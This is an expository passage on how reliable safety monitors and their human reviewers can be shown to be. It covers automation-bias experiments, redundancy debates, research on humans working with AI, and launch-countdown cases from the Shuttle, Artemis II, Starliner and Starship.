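In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts now are whether the test equipment behaves like the real system and whether the program that checks the test results is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also say they never meant to set one numerical limit for all software, because the evidence engineers can collect differs between systems.

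A large number of simulated tests can also be misleading if many are nearly the same. Suppose engineers inject 30 kinds of fault in 100 slightly different forms each, and a monitor catches all 3,000. If the monitor tends to catch either every form of a fault or none, the results are closer to evidence from 30 independent tests than from 3,000. They then support an upper limit of about 10% on the miss rate, instead of 0.1%.

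Engineers also inject only the faults they can imagine. A test that froze one angle-of-attack sensor at a time would not have revealed what happened on XL Airways flight 888T, where two froze at nearly the same angle. A simulator can also leave out whatever its designers overlooked. If engineers train a monitor on simulated leaks and test it on leaks from the same simulator, it may do well in the test but badly on a real tank.

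### What standards and regulators ask for

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the highest of its four safety levels. The standard also notes that showing extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

British nuclear practice has dealt with the problem by limiting the reliability that engineers may claim. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that, under the guidelines, engineers never assumed a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By 2012, according to Littlewood and Rushby, a limit of 1 in 100,000 was also recommended for common-cause faults. A plant that needs a lower overall risk must get it from separate protection.

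For machine learning, the National Academies committee recommends dividing the system's intended use into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, so that good results in common situations can't hide bad ones in rare situations. A separate team should collect the test data.

Europe is still developing its aviation rules for AI. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026, it released draft guidance that covers more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

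In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that using AI must not lower safety expectations. It asks for evidence in proportion to the risk, including tests in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, proof that the data represent real use, and control over changes to the system. It does not specify how many failure-free tests are required. Operators must also watch for declining performance after deployment, which could reveal some situations that testers did not foresee.

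The paper proposes exempting some AI tools from formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This exemption is harder to apply to a monitor, because a monitor that misses a hazard may raise no alarm for anyone to check. A reviewer would have to examine the data from periods when the monitor raised no alarm, as well as the alarms it did raise.

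## What a human reviewer adds, and what weakens the review

A human reviewer can catch hazards that every monitor misses. A reviewer can also use knowledge that the monitors lack, as Jenny Howard did when she had the temperature limits switched off during Shuttle flight 51-F. But reviewers make mistakes, and some of those mistakes depend on what the monitors report, because people tend to look less carefully when an automated aid reports nothing wrong.

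### The miss rate that matters

Suppose a set of monitors misses 1% of leaks, and a reviewer can stop the countdown whatever the monitors report. A leak gets through only if the reviewer also misses it:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = q \times h_{\text{silent}}$$

Here $q$ is the monitors' miss rate, and $h_{\text{silent}}$ is the probability that the reviewer misses a leak when no monitor has raised an alarm. A reviewer who misses 10% of leaks when working alone, and does equally well when no monitor has raised an alarm, cuts the joint miss rate from 1% to 0.1%. If the reviewer misses 60% of leaks in that situation, the joint miss rate falls only to 0.6%.

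There are two reasons to expect $h_{\text{silent}}$ to be higher than the reviewer's miss rate without the monitors. The leaks that monitors miss may be unusually hard for people to see too. The reviewer may also conclude from the monitors' silence that there is nothing to find. A team that tests its reviewers on ordinary leaks, without the monitors, will measure neither effect.

The calculation changes if the reviewer has to approve each alarm before the countdown stops. The reviewer can then block correct alarms, which happens with probability $h_{\text{alarm}}$ for each one:

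$$P(\text{miss}) = q\,h_{\text{silent}} + (1-q)\,h_{\text{alarm}}$$

The monitors alone miss 1% of leaks. If the reviewer misses 60% of those and wrongly dismisses 2% of correct alarms, the system misses 2.6% of leaks. At the same 60% miss rate, the review increases misses if the reviewer dismisses more than about one correct alarm in 250. Review may still be worthwhile if it removes many false alarms.

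### Gauges that nobody checked

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, without checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka also describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

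The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups had the same events, so the difficulty of the events can't explain the difference. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them even though the gauges or map showed they were wrong.

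Overconfidence in the aid does not fully explain these errors, because students thought, on average, that it missed about 19% of events, three times the true figure. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

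### A silent aid in breast screening

Students in a simulator have little at stake and little experience. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied specialists who read breast X-rays and decide which women to recall for more tests. In an earlier trial, these specialists had used a computer aid that marks suspicious areas, and it made no significant difference to their average accuracy.

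For the new study, the researchers chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the aid had missed. The aid had marked the right place in 10 of the cancers, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9. Twenty readers judged the cases with the aid's output. They missed so many cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the aid.

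| What the aid had done | Cancers missed by readers without the aid | Cancers missed by readers with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the right place | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only wrong places | 34% | 47% |
| Marked nothing | 54% | 79% |

Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. The remaining 24 make it possible to separate the two effects on $h_{\text{silent}}$. Readers without the aid missed 27% of these 24 cancers overall but 46% of the ones the aid had left unmarked, so the unmarked cancers were harder for people too. Readers who could see that the aid had marked nothing missed 67% of the unmarked cancers.

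The rise from 46% to 67% may overstate the effect of the missing marks, because the researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups. The group with the aid also missed more of the correctly marked cancers and recalled slightly fewer healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but readers in that group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Such reluctance would not easily explain why the gap was largest for unmarked cancers, though only five of those remained after the researchers removed the invisible ones.

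The readers may not have been careless. Some may have noticed an ambiguous shadow and dismissed it because the aid had not marked it. This can be sensible if the aid rarely misses a cancer, but it means the reader's decision is no longer a separate check on the aid. In this study the aid missed two thirds of the cancers, about twice the proportion it missed in the earlier trial, and nobody had warned the readers. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the proportion had not changed.

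### Work that looks finished

The same problem affects people who supervise AI agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and sometimes had one they missed.

Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they often missed other faults while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a review worked.

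Before this experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry or after the system had been right many times. Some didn't notice that they had stopped checking until something visibly went wrong, and people reviewing monitors that are nearly always right get few such reminders.

### Crying wolf

Too many false alarms cause the opposite problem. People come to expect alarms to be false and respond slowly or not at all, which is called the cry-wolf effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human over-reliance to language models, notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid.

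Even an accurate monitor can have this effect if the hazard is rare. If one countdown in 1,000 has a leak, a single leak monitor from the earlier example raises about 20 false alarms for each real one. A reviewer who must approve its alarms would have to recognize nearly every real one to avoid increasing the miss rate.

When a monitor raises many false alarms, its reviewer can start to ignore some alarms but still trust the monitor when it is silent. In earlier tests, the breast-screening aid had placed about two marks per case, most of which could not have been cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers therefore found the absence of a mark more informative than its presence.

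### Two people checking the same automation

If two reviewers each independently missed 60% of unflagged leaks, 36% would get past both. But each may work less hard because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. The second person in each pair helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems. Pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. Skitka did not record how often each person checked the instruments, so the experiment did not show why.

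In a simulated control room in 2007, Domeinski and colleagues found that people who believed they had a partner checked the automation less often and were more likely to miss its failures, according to Cymek, Jahn and Manzey in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Domeinski's team did not compare the combined work of a pair with that of one person.

Cymek and colleagues made that comparison in 2016 with 36 people, nearly all of them students. An automated system in a simulated chemical plant gave 144 diagnoses, which participants could check against the raw data while doing two other tasks.

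| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 22% |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 41% |
| At least one of the two partners | 125 | 13% |
| Two people each checking as often as a person alone, if independent | 137 | 5% |

The last row is a calculation, and the others are measured averages. Pairs left fewer diagnoses unchecked than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a real benefit. The pairs' advantage came mostly in the first eight minutes of a 48-minute session. After that, solo participants checked more often, while those with partners checked slightly less.

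The automation in this experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many faults they missed. Two later experiments by Cymek, in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

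### Sagan's warning about redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, in three ways:

- An added part can bring a new common cause of failure. An extra engine makes it less likely that an aircraft loses all its power, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. An extra guard could be working for the attackers.
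- People may shirk because they expect someone else to act.
- People may feel safer because of the extra protection and take greater risks.

All three can apply to reviewers. A second reviewer who corrects a setting by hand can introduce an error that affects every monitor. A launch team that knows several people have reviewed the data may accept a reading it would otherwise have questioned.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reproduces a calculation Sagan used to illustrate shirking. In it, one guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are each 60% effective, and if they succeed or fail independently, at least one succeeds 84% of the time. With six guards, each one's effectiveness falls to zero.

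Bunn replied that this result depends on assuming that each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed amount. If each one reduces it by a fixed proportion instead, the group does much better, as the table shows.

| Number of guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each added guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each added guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
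| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn also pointed out that some guards may work better in a larger group, because they may stand and fight if they have enough colleagues but run away if they expect to lose. There was no public data on how strong these effects were, so he recommended measuring them in exercises.

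In another reply, *Redundancy and nuclear security* (2004), Apostolakis considered Sagan's kind of redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security. According to Ghaffarzadegan in *How a System Backfires*, Apostolakis doubted that each guard could necessarily do the whole job, as a redundant machine part can. Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the dangers of redundancy, while Carroll argued that redundancy's most important effect is to make people feel safe.

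Ghaffarzadegan also built a simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common causes made security decline after a certain point, and shirking wasted effort and made the common causes worse. Overcompensation, or taking greater risks, did not cause a decline by itself but made the system more vulnerable to a common cause. A simulation can show what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but not how strong the effects are in practice.

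The experiments on pairs give a first measurement of shirking. Having a partner reduced both checking and fault detection by about 25%, slightly more than the 20% loss that Sagan's calculation assumes for a second guard. With a 25% loss, two people who would each catch 75% of faults alone would together catch 81% if their misses were independent, which is still a small gain over one person. The experiments don't show what happens with three or more people, where Sagan's and Bunn's assumptions differ most.

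### Do people and AI do better together?

Other researchers have studied whether a person working with an AI system does better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations so that they could compare very different tasks.

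On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In two tasks from the same experiment, the AI alone was 73% accurate. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than letting the AI decide. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

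In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore apply most directly to reviewers who can overrule a monitor in either direction. A reviewer who can only add a stop cannot increase the monitors' miss rate, however poor their judgment, but can still cause unnecessary stops. The experiments measured average performance, which can hide changes in rare but serious misses.

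*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. However, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents help keep up to date, found the loss again in a newer and almost entirely separate set of studies, which suggests that the problem was not fading. People working with generative AI did better than they did alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

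How people work with the AI may explain part of the shortfall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions were right, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results were somewhat better in the experiments that did, though the evidence is tentative.

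The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined the diagnoses of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different kinds of error. Diverse monitors provide the same benefit, but a reviewer can lose it by adopting the AI's answer instead of forming a separate one.

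### When review works better

Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification themselves before seeing an AI's advice. Members of the general public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for US Army cadets at West Point. These rates are low, but the experiment didn't test problems that the AI failed to mention. The cadets were also no more willing than the public to accept correct advice.

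Telling people to look first may not be enough. The breast-screening readers were told to examine the X-rays before looking at the aid's marks, but they did not have to record a decision before seeing them. If they had, missing marks could not have influenced that first decision. In the data on the 24 visible cancers, this might have kept their miss rate on unmarked cancers near 46% instead of 67%, though it would not have made those cancers easier to see. Hiding the monitors' results is also harder in a control room, because anyone who hears no alarm knows the monitors have not detected a problem.

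Reviewers need access to the original readings, but they also need to check them. The students in the 1999 experiment had perfectly accurate gauges and still missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce. The programmers supervising an AI agent could test its code, but often chose tests that could not reveal the fault. A useful review therefore includes a specific check that would give a different result if the hazard were present, such as comparing a tank's pressure with its vent-valve positions.

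An explanation from the AI does not replace such a check. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch.

Checking also has to be quick enough that people will do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer. A reviewer who must open three screens to see a pressure trend will probably check it less often than one who has it on display, especially near the end of a countdown.

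Training helps with some errors more than others. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about automation bias followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce these errors, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events students missed.

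Practice on realistic faults might do more, if it includes faults that no monitor flags and if reviewers learn afterwards what they missed. Such exercises would also measure $h_{\text{silent}}$ directly. To support a claim that a reviewer misses at most 10% of unflagged faults, the reviewer would have to catch about 30 in a row. A reviewer who misses only 5% would have about a one in five chance of doing so. The exercises may also overstate how well reviewers perform, because people who know they are being tested expect something to go wrong. Mixing the faults into long, uneventful sessions, without announcing when they will occur, would make the measurement more realistic.

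## How people and computers share a launch countdown

During a launch countdown, people make the decisions that allow time for discussion, and computers make the ones needed within seconds. Both use launch commit criteria, the written conditions for continuing the countdown to launch. These include rules about the weather, such as cumulus clouds and ground winds, and about the rocket, such as how many of its sensors must work. If a criterion isn't met, the team can hold the countdown and fix the problem, call off the launch for the day, or issue a waiver, which is a recorded decision to proceed anyway.

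### Artemis II's final ten minutes

Artemis II, the first crewed flight of SLS and Orion, lifted off on 1 April 2026. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) shows how control passed from people to computers. The countdown began two days earlier and included planned holds, when the clock stopped while engineers reviewed data and dealt with small problems. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson gave permission to start fueling at 7:33 a.m. At 6:19 p.m., the team extended the last planned hold, with ten minutes left on the countdown clock, because engineers needed more time.

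Three minutes later Blackwell-Thompson held the go/no-go poll, in which the controller at each responsible console states whether launch may proceed. NASA describes a unanimous "go" as the sign that the mission is ready. The poll resembles the any-one rule because one controller can stop the countdown. But it catches fewer misses than that rule would with redundant monitors, because the controllers mostly watch different things. If the engine team overlooks a bad valve, the weather officer is unlikely to notice it.

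At 6:25 p.m. the ground launch sequencer, a computer system at the launch site, took over. It pressurized the tanks, switched equipment to flight mode and checked thousands of sensors. For 1,000 independent checks to stop no more than 1% of safe countdowns, each must raise a false alarm no more than about once in 100,000 countdowns.

A hold was still possible after the sequencer took over, but it became more costly as liftoff approached.

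| Time before liftoff | What a stop would mean |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | The team can wait for as long as the launch window allows, then resume |
| Between 6 minutes and 1 minute 30 seconds | The team can wait up to 3 minutes, then must go back to the ten-minute mark |
| From 1 minute 30 seconds until the rocket's computer takes over | The team must go back to the ten-minute mark |
| After the rocket's computer takes over, at about 30 seconds | The attempt is over for the day |

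The two-hour window opened at 6:24 p.m., so a hold at the six-minute mark could have lasted about an hour and 49 minutes. Later holds had to be shorter, apparently because the rocket was gradually cut off from ground supplies. Just after the six-minute mark, the ground equipment stopped topping up the core stage's hydrogen, which constantly boils off. It stopped topping up the oxygen at four minutes, and parts of the rocket then switched to their own batteries.

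Thirty-three seconds before liftoff, the ground sequencer sent the command to hand over control, and three seconds later the rocket's own flight computer took over. The main engines started about six seconds before liftoff, and the solid boosters, which cannot be shut down, lit at zero.

### A hot battery and a broken radio link

Earlier that afternoon, the team had dealt with two problems that no computer could resolve. One was a high temperature reading from a battery in the launch abort system, which pulls the capsule away from a failing rocket. The battery served the controller of the motor that steers the capsule during an escape. Engineers investigated and concluded that the sensor was probably wrong and the battery was fine, so the countdown continued.

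The engineers may well have been right to blame the sensor, since sensors often fail. But if nine in ten such readings came from bad sensors, a team that always blamed the sensor would be right nine times in ten and still miss every overheating battery. To do better, the team would need other evidence, such as the battery's voltage or a second temperature reading nearby. NASA's updates give the engineers' conclusion without the evidence for it. The successful launch doesn't confirm the conclusion either, because the crew never needed the abort system.

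The other fault was in the flight termination system, which lets people on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course and threatens the public. At 5 p.m. NASA reported a communication problem between the ground and this system that could have blocked the destruct signal. The launch was "no-go" without assurance that the signal would get through. Engineers devised a way to verify the system, and by 5:15 they had resolved the problem and confirmed with a test that the hardware was ready.

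A link that was still broken should have failed the test, so the result gave the team a stronger reason to continue than a judgment that the equipment was probably fine. The team could also run the test in the time available, whereas a battery deep inside a fueled rocket is harder to test.

### One slow computer out of three

On 1 June 2024, the countdown for Boeing's Starliner capsule stopped automatically with two astronauts aboard and 3 minutes and 50 seconds to go. United Launch Alliance (ULA), which built the Atlas V rocket, used three redundant ground computers to control the last part of the countdown. According to SpaceNews, a card in one of them came online more slowly than the matching cards in the other two after a planned hold.

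To ensure the crew's safety, all three computers had to be working before the final phase of the countdown could begin (NASA, 2024). Two were working normally, which would have been enough to continue under a two-out-of-three rule.

The stricter rule makes sense because voting protects against later failures only if enough computers are working at the start. If three computers begin the last four minutes and one fails, the other two can outvote it, but with only two, there is no way to tell which is right when one gives a wrong answer. Suppose each computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during those minutes, independently of the others. Starting with three, the chance of losing the majority is about 3 in 100 million. Starting with two, the chance that at least one fails is about 2 in 10,000, more than 6,000 times as high.

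The price is more needless stops, which ULA could accept because the rocket was still safe on the pad.

Engineers traced the slow card to a faulty power supply. The same supply also powered a card that controlled valves for topping up the rocket's upper stage. Those valves had malfunctioned earlier in the countdown, so two problems that looked separate had a single cause. ULA replaced the whole rack of cards, and Starliner launched on 5 June.

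### Stopping after the engines light

Many rockets start their liquid-fuel engines a few seconds before liftoff so that computers can check them while the rocket is still on the ground. The Shuttle's three engines lit 0.12 seconds apart, starting 6.6 seconds before liftoff. If one performed poorly, the computers had to shut down all three before the solid boosters lit, with no time to ask a person.

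NASA's *STS-41D and the First Space Shuttle Launch Pad Abort* describes the five shuttle launch pad aborts. The table also includes two aborts from July 2026, when SpaceX's Starship and Falcon 9 shut down at ignition within four days of each other.

| Date | Rocket | What went wrong at ignition | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1984 | Shuttle Discovery | One engine did not light | Faulty engine |
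| July 1985 | Shuttle Challenger | A coolant valve seemed to close too slowly | Faulty sensor |
| March 1993 | Shuttle Columbia | One engine did not reach full power | A fragment of rubber made a valve leak |
| August 1993 | Shuttle Discovery | A fuel-flow sensor gave a bad reading | Faulty sensor |
| August 1994 | Shuttle Endeavour | A turbine's discharge temperature read dangerously high | Not stated |
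| 16 July 2026 | Starship | Four of 33 engines did not start properly | Ice in the oxygen pumps |
| 20 July 2026 | Falcon 9 | All nine engines lit, then shut down | Not announced that day |

At least two of the five Shuttle aborts were therefore false alarms. The July 1985 abort came 17 days before flight 51-F, during which other faulty sensors shut down an engine on the climb.

These stops cause more work and delay than a hold at six minutes. After the false alarm of August 1993, workers replaced all three engines, and Discovery launched a month late. A rocket on the pad is also less safe with hot engines than before any attempt to start them. In June 1984, leaking hydrogen burned with an invisible flame at the back of Discovery. If the six astronauts had left the Shuttle at once, they would have run through it.

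People also had trouble working out what the computers had done. Engine 1 had never lit, but the displays showed that the computers had not shut it down, which could have meant that it was still burning while the Shuttle sat on the pad. The crew and controllers worked out what had happened after some confusion. A display that distinguished "never started" from "not shut down" would have spared them that confusion.

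### What stopped Starship and Falcon 9

Starship's countdown on 16 July 2026 paused briefly with one minute left and resumed, according to *No-Go For Starship Today, Next Try Maybe Next Week*. As the engines began to light, the booster's automatic checks triggered a hold and shut the engines down. Billings and Cameron (2026), in *Unlucky number 13?*, report that the rocket stayed upright and intact while SpaceX began draining its propellant. SpaceX founder Elon Musk said that engines failing to ignite had triggered the abort, according to Spaceflight Now's *Post-ignition anomaly causes abort of SpaceX's Starship Flight 13* (2026).

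Spaceflight Now's *Launch preview* (2026) reports that Musk first said at least two engines would have to be removed. According to Frickenschmidt's *Lucky 13* (2026), SpaceX later found that the liquid oxygen pumps of six engines had spun abnormally because moisture in them froze when it met the cold propellant.

The engine failures had a common cause, and the alarm was correct. The problem had affected six pumps, although only four engines had visibly failed to start. SpaceX replaced the affected engines and refilled the booster with propellant as a test. On 24 July all 33 engines lit and Starship flew.

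Before this flight, SpaceX updated the booster's engine alarms and abort limits to match the conditions it had seen with many engines firing together. On the previous flight, in May, problems with five of the 33 engines had contributed to the booster's failed return. A limit that works for a single engine on a test stand may be too tight or too loose when 32 others are shaking the same structure.

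SpaceX gave no immediate reason for the Falcon 9 abort, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX suffers rare, last-second Falcon 9 rocket launch abort* (2026). It is unclear from the report whether the fault was in the engines or a sensor. Such aborts are uncommon on this rocket. This would have been its 667th launch, and its last abort after ignition was apparently in June 2024.

People can try to restart a countdown after an automatic stop. During Starship's first attempt in May 2026, the clock paused at 40 seconds because of a launch tower problem. Ars Technica's *Ground system issue scrubs first launch of SpaceX's Starship V3 rocket* (2026) reports that the team tried repeatedly to resume before giving up for the day. Repeated attempts are reasonable if engineers understand the fault and have fixed it. Otherwise, each new attempt increases the chance that an intermittent fault will pass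 the check by luck. A check that catches a fault 90% of the time has about a 41% chance of missing it at least once in five independent attempts.

### When a computer may destroy the rocket

Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watches a rocket's path and sends a radio signal to destroy it if it strays too far. On many newer rockets, an onboard computer makes this decision. It works out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, then compares the position and speed with limits engineers loaded before launch. If the rocket crosses a limit, the computer fires explosive charges to destroy it. SpaceX's Falcon 9 began relying on such an autonomous system in February 2017.

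One reason for the change is cost, because a launch site needs fewer tracking radars and radio transmitters, and fewer people to run them. The site can also prepare for the next launch sooner, and autonomous systems can follow several boosters at once as they return to land. Another reason is speed, because the computer doesn't have to wait for data to reach the ground, a person to react and a signal to travel back.

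Removing the radio link also removes its errors. In May 2017, on the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, safety officers in New Zealand lost tracking data and ended the flight, as their rules required. The rocket was working properly. Rocket Lab's investigation found that a contractor had set up some of the ground equipment incorrectly, while the company's own equipment was still receiving good data. The officers depended on a single route for their information, and that route was faulty. On Artemis II, which kept the traditional arrangement, the fault in the same kind of link nearly forced a launch attempt to be called off.

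A wrong limit or a software fault can affect every redundant computer in an autonomous system, and nobody on the ground can step in if the system misses a rocket that is off course. The charges can also be too weak to break up the rocket in time. On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the computer issued the destruct command after the rocket had lost control and begun to tumble. The detonators fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

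People still choose the limits that the computer applies, but they do so weeks or months before the flight, when they can test the limits on thousands of simulated failures and argue about the results. A safety officer has only seconds to decide, but may recognize a situation that the people who wrote the limits did not think of.

### Sensors that read "wet" when they break

Between 2005 and 2007, people repeatedly had to decide what to do about fuel-level sensors in the Shuttle's external tank. *STS-114*, a NASA case study by Ransom, explains that four sensors sat about four feet above the bottom of the hydrogen tank. They were supposed to shut down the main engines if hydrogen ran low because of a leak or unexpectedly high use. An engine that kept running on oxygen alone could spin its pumps faster and faster until it caught fire or exploded.

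Each sensor was a platinum wire whose electrical resistance depended on its temperature. An electronics box in the Shuttle passed a constant current through the wire and measured the voltage. When liquid hydrogen at −423 degrees Fahrenheit covered the wire, the voltage fell below a preset level and the sensor read "wet". Above the liquid, the voltage rose and the sensor read "dry".

If a wire or connection broke, the sensor also read "wet", as if it were covered in fuel, so in flight it would have failed to detect an empty tank. To find such faults before launch, engineers sent a command that simulated an empty tank and checked that each sensor changed to "dry".

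False "dry" readings were also dangerous, because they could make the computers stop healthy engines and leave the Shuttle short of orbit. The computers therefore discarded the first "dry" reading, in case it came from a bad sensor. They shut down the engines only if at least two of the remaining three sensors also read "dry".

After the loss of Challenger in 1986, NASA's launch commit criteria required all four sensors to work.

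### The countdown of July 2005

Discovery's flight in July 2005 was to be the first since the loss of Columbia two and a half years earlier. The sensors had already given wrong readings in April, when engineers filled the tank as a test. Sensor 4 failed to read "wet" in a full tank, and sensor 3 still read "wet" up to 90 minutes after the tank was empty. Engineers replaced the electronics box and a cable harness, then filled the tank again in May. All four sensors worked, which suggested that the old parts had been at fault.

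One successful test was weak evidence because the fault was intermittent. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, a single success rules out, with 95% confidence, only a fault that appears more than 95% of the time. A fault that appeared in half of all fuelings would have had a 50% chance of being absent during the May test.

On 13 July, as the crew prepared to board, sensor 4 failed to change to "dry" on command, and NASA called off the launch. As workers drained the tank, sensor 2, which had never caused trouble before, also got stuck on "wet".

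Engineers spent almost two weeks looking for the cause. They checked the wiring from end to end, heated and shook components beyond flight levels, and took an electronics box apart, but nothing they found explained the failures. The fault appeared only when the tank was full of liquid hydrogen, and the sensors' acceptance tests had used liquid nitrogen, which is safer but about 100 degrees warmer. Each tank could also withstand only a limited number of fuelings. Engineers couldn't inspect the sensors after a flight, because the tank burned up on every mission.

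### From four working sensors to three

The managers then had to decide whether Discovery could fly if a sensor failed again. They approved a conditional change to the criteria, which allowed a launch with three working sensors out of four. Ransom records several arguments for it:

- Technicians had replaced and retested all the hardware connected with the failure.
- The retired engineer who designed the electronics box said that he had always intended the fourth sensor as a spare. He knew that nobody could repair a sensor in a fueled tank, so he had provided one that could fail on the ground.
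- The sensors would matter only if a large hydrogen leak or something similar emptied the tank early. In the history of the Shuttle, they had never had to shut down an engine.
- The signals from sensors 1 and 2 went through different connectors from those of sensors 3 and 4, and each sensor had its own circuit in the electronics box.
- The Shuttle had other systems that protected the engines.

The designer's account is the most specific argument for the new rule because it explains why there were four sensors. The low chance of needing the sensors is also a good reason to accept some extra risk. But the clean record is weak evidence that they would have worked. The tank had never run dry early, so more than a hundred flights had never tested whether the sensors would miss an empty tank.

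The risk added by the change depends on the exact voting rule. The managers treated two working sensors as enough for a shutdown. But if the computers always threw away the first "dry" reading, they would need three. The table shows both cases, assuming that each working sensor has a 1% chance of getting stuck on "wet" after launch, independently of the others.

| "Dry" readings needed for a shutdown | Empty tank missed, four working at launch | Empty tank missed, three working at launch |
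|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.0004% | 0.03% |
| Three | 0.06% | 3.0% |

Whether the system needs two "dry" readings or three, launching with one dead sensor makes a miss at least 50 times as likely. If two are enough, the chance of a miss is still small. If three are needed, every remaining sensor has to work.

The weakest assumption was that the sensors would fail independently. On 13 July faults appeared in sensor 4 and then in sensor 2, which belonged to different pairs, so the separate connectors reassured the managers less than if the faults had stayed within one pair. Without knowing the cause, nobody could rule out that it would affect a third sensor during the flight. Replacing hardware didn't remove this doubt, since engineers had replaced hardware in the spring and the problem had come back.

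According to Ransom, the managers heard and openly debated every doubt before they approved the launch. On 26 July the countdown went smoothly, all four sensors worked, and Discovery flew safely. The team never had to use the relaxed rule that day, so the flight was not evidence that the rule was safe.

### The fault in the connector

The sensors still failed occasionally, and the failures halted launch attempts for two missions in 2006. Meanwhile, NASA improved the wiring and monitoring without knowing what was wrong. The Shuttle kept flying, partly because the rule had been relaxed.

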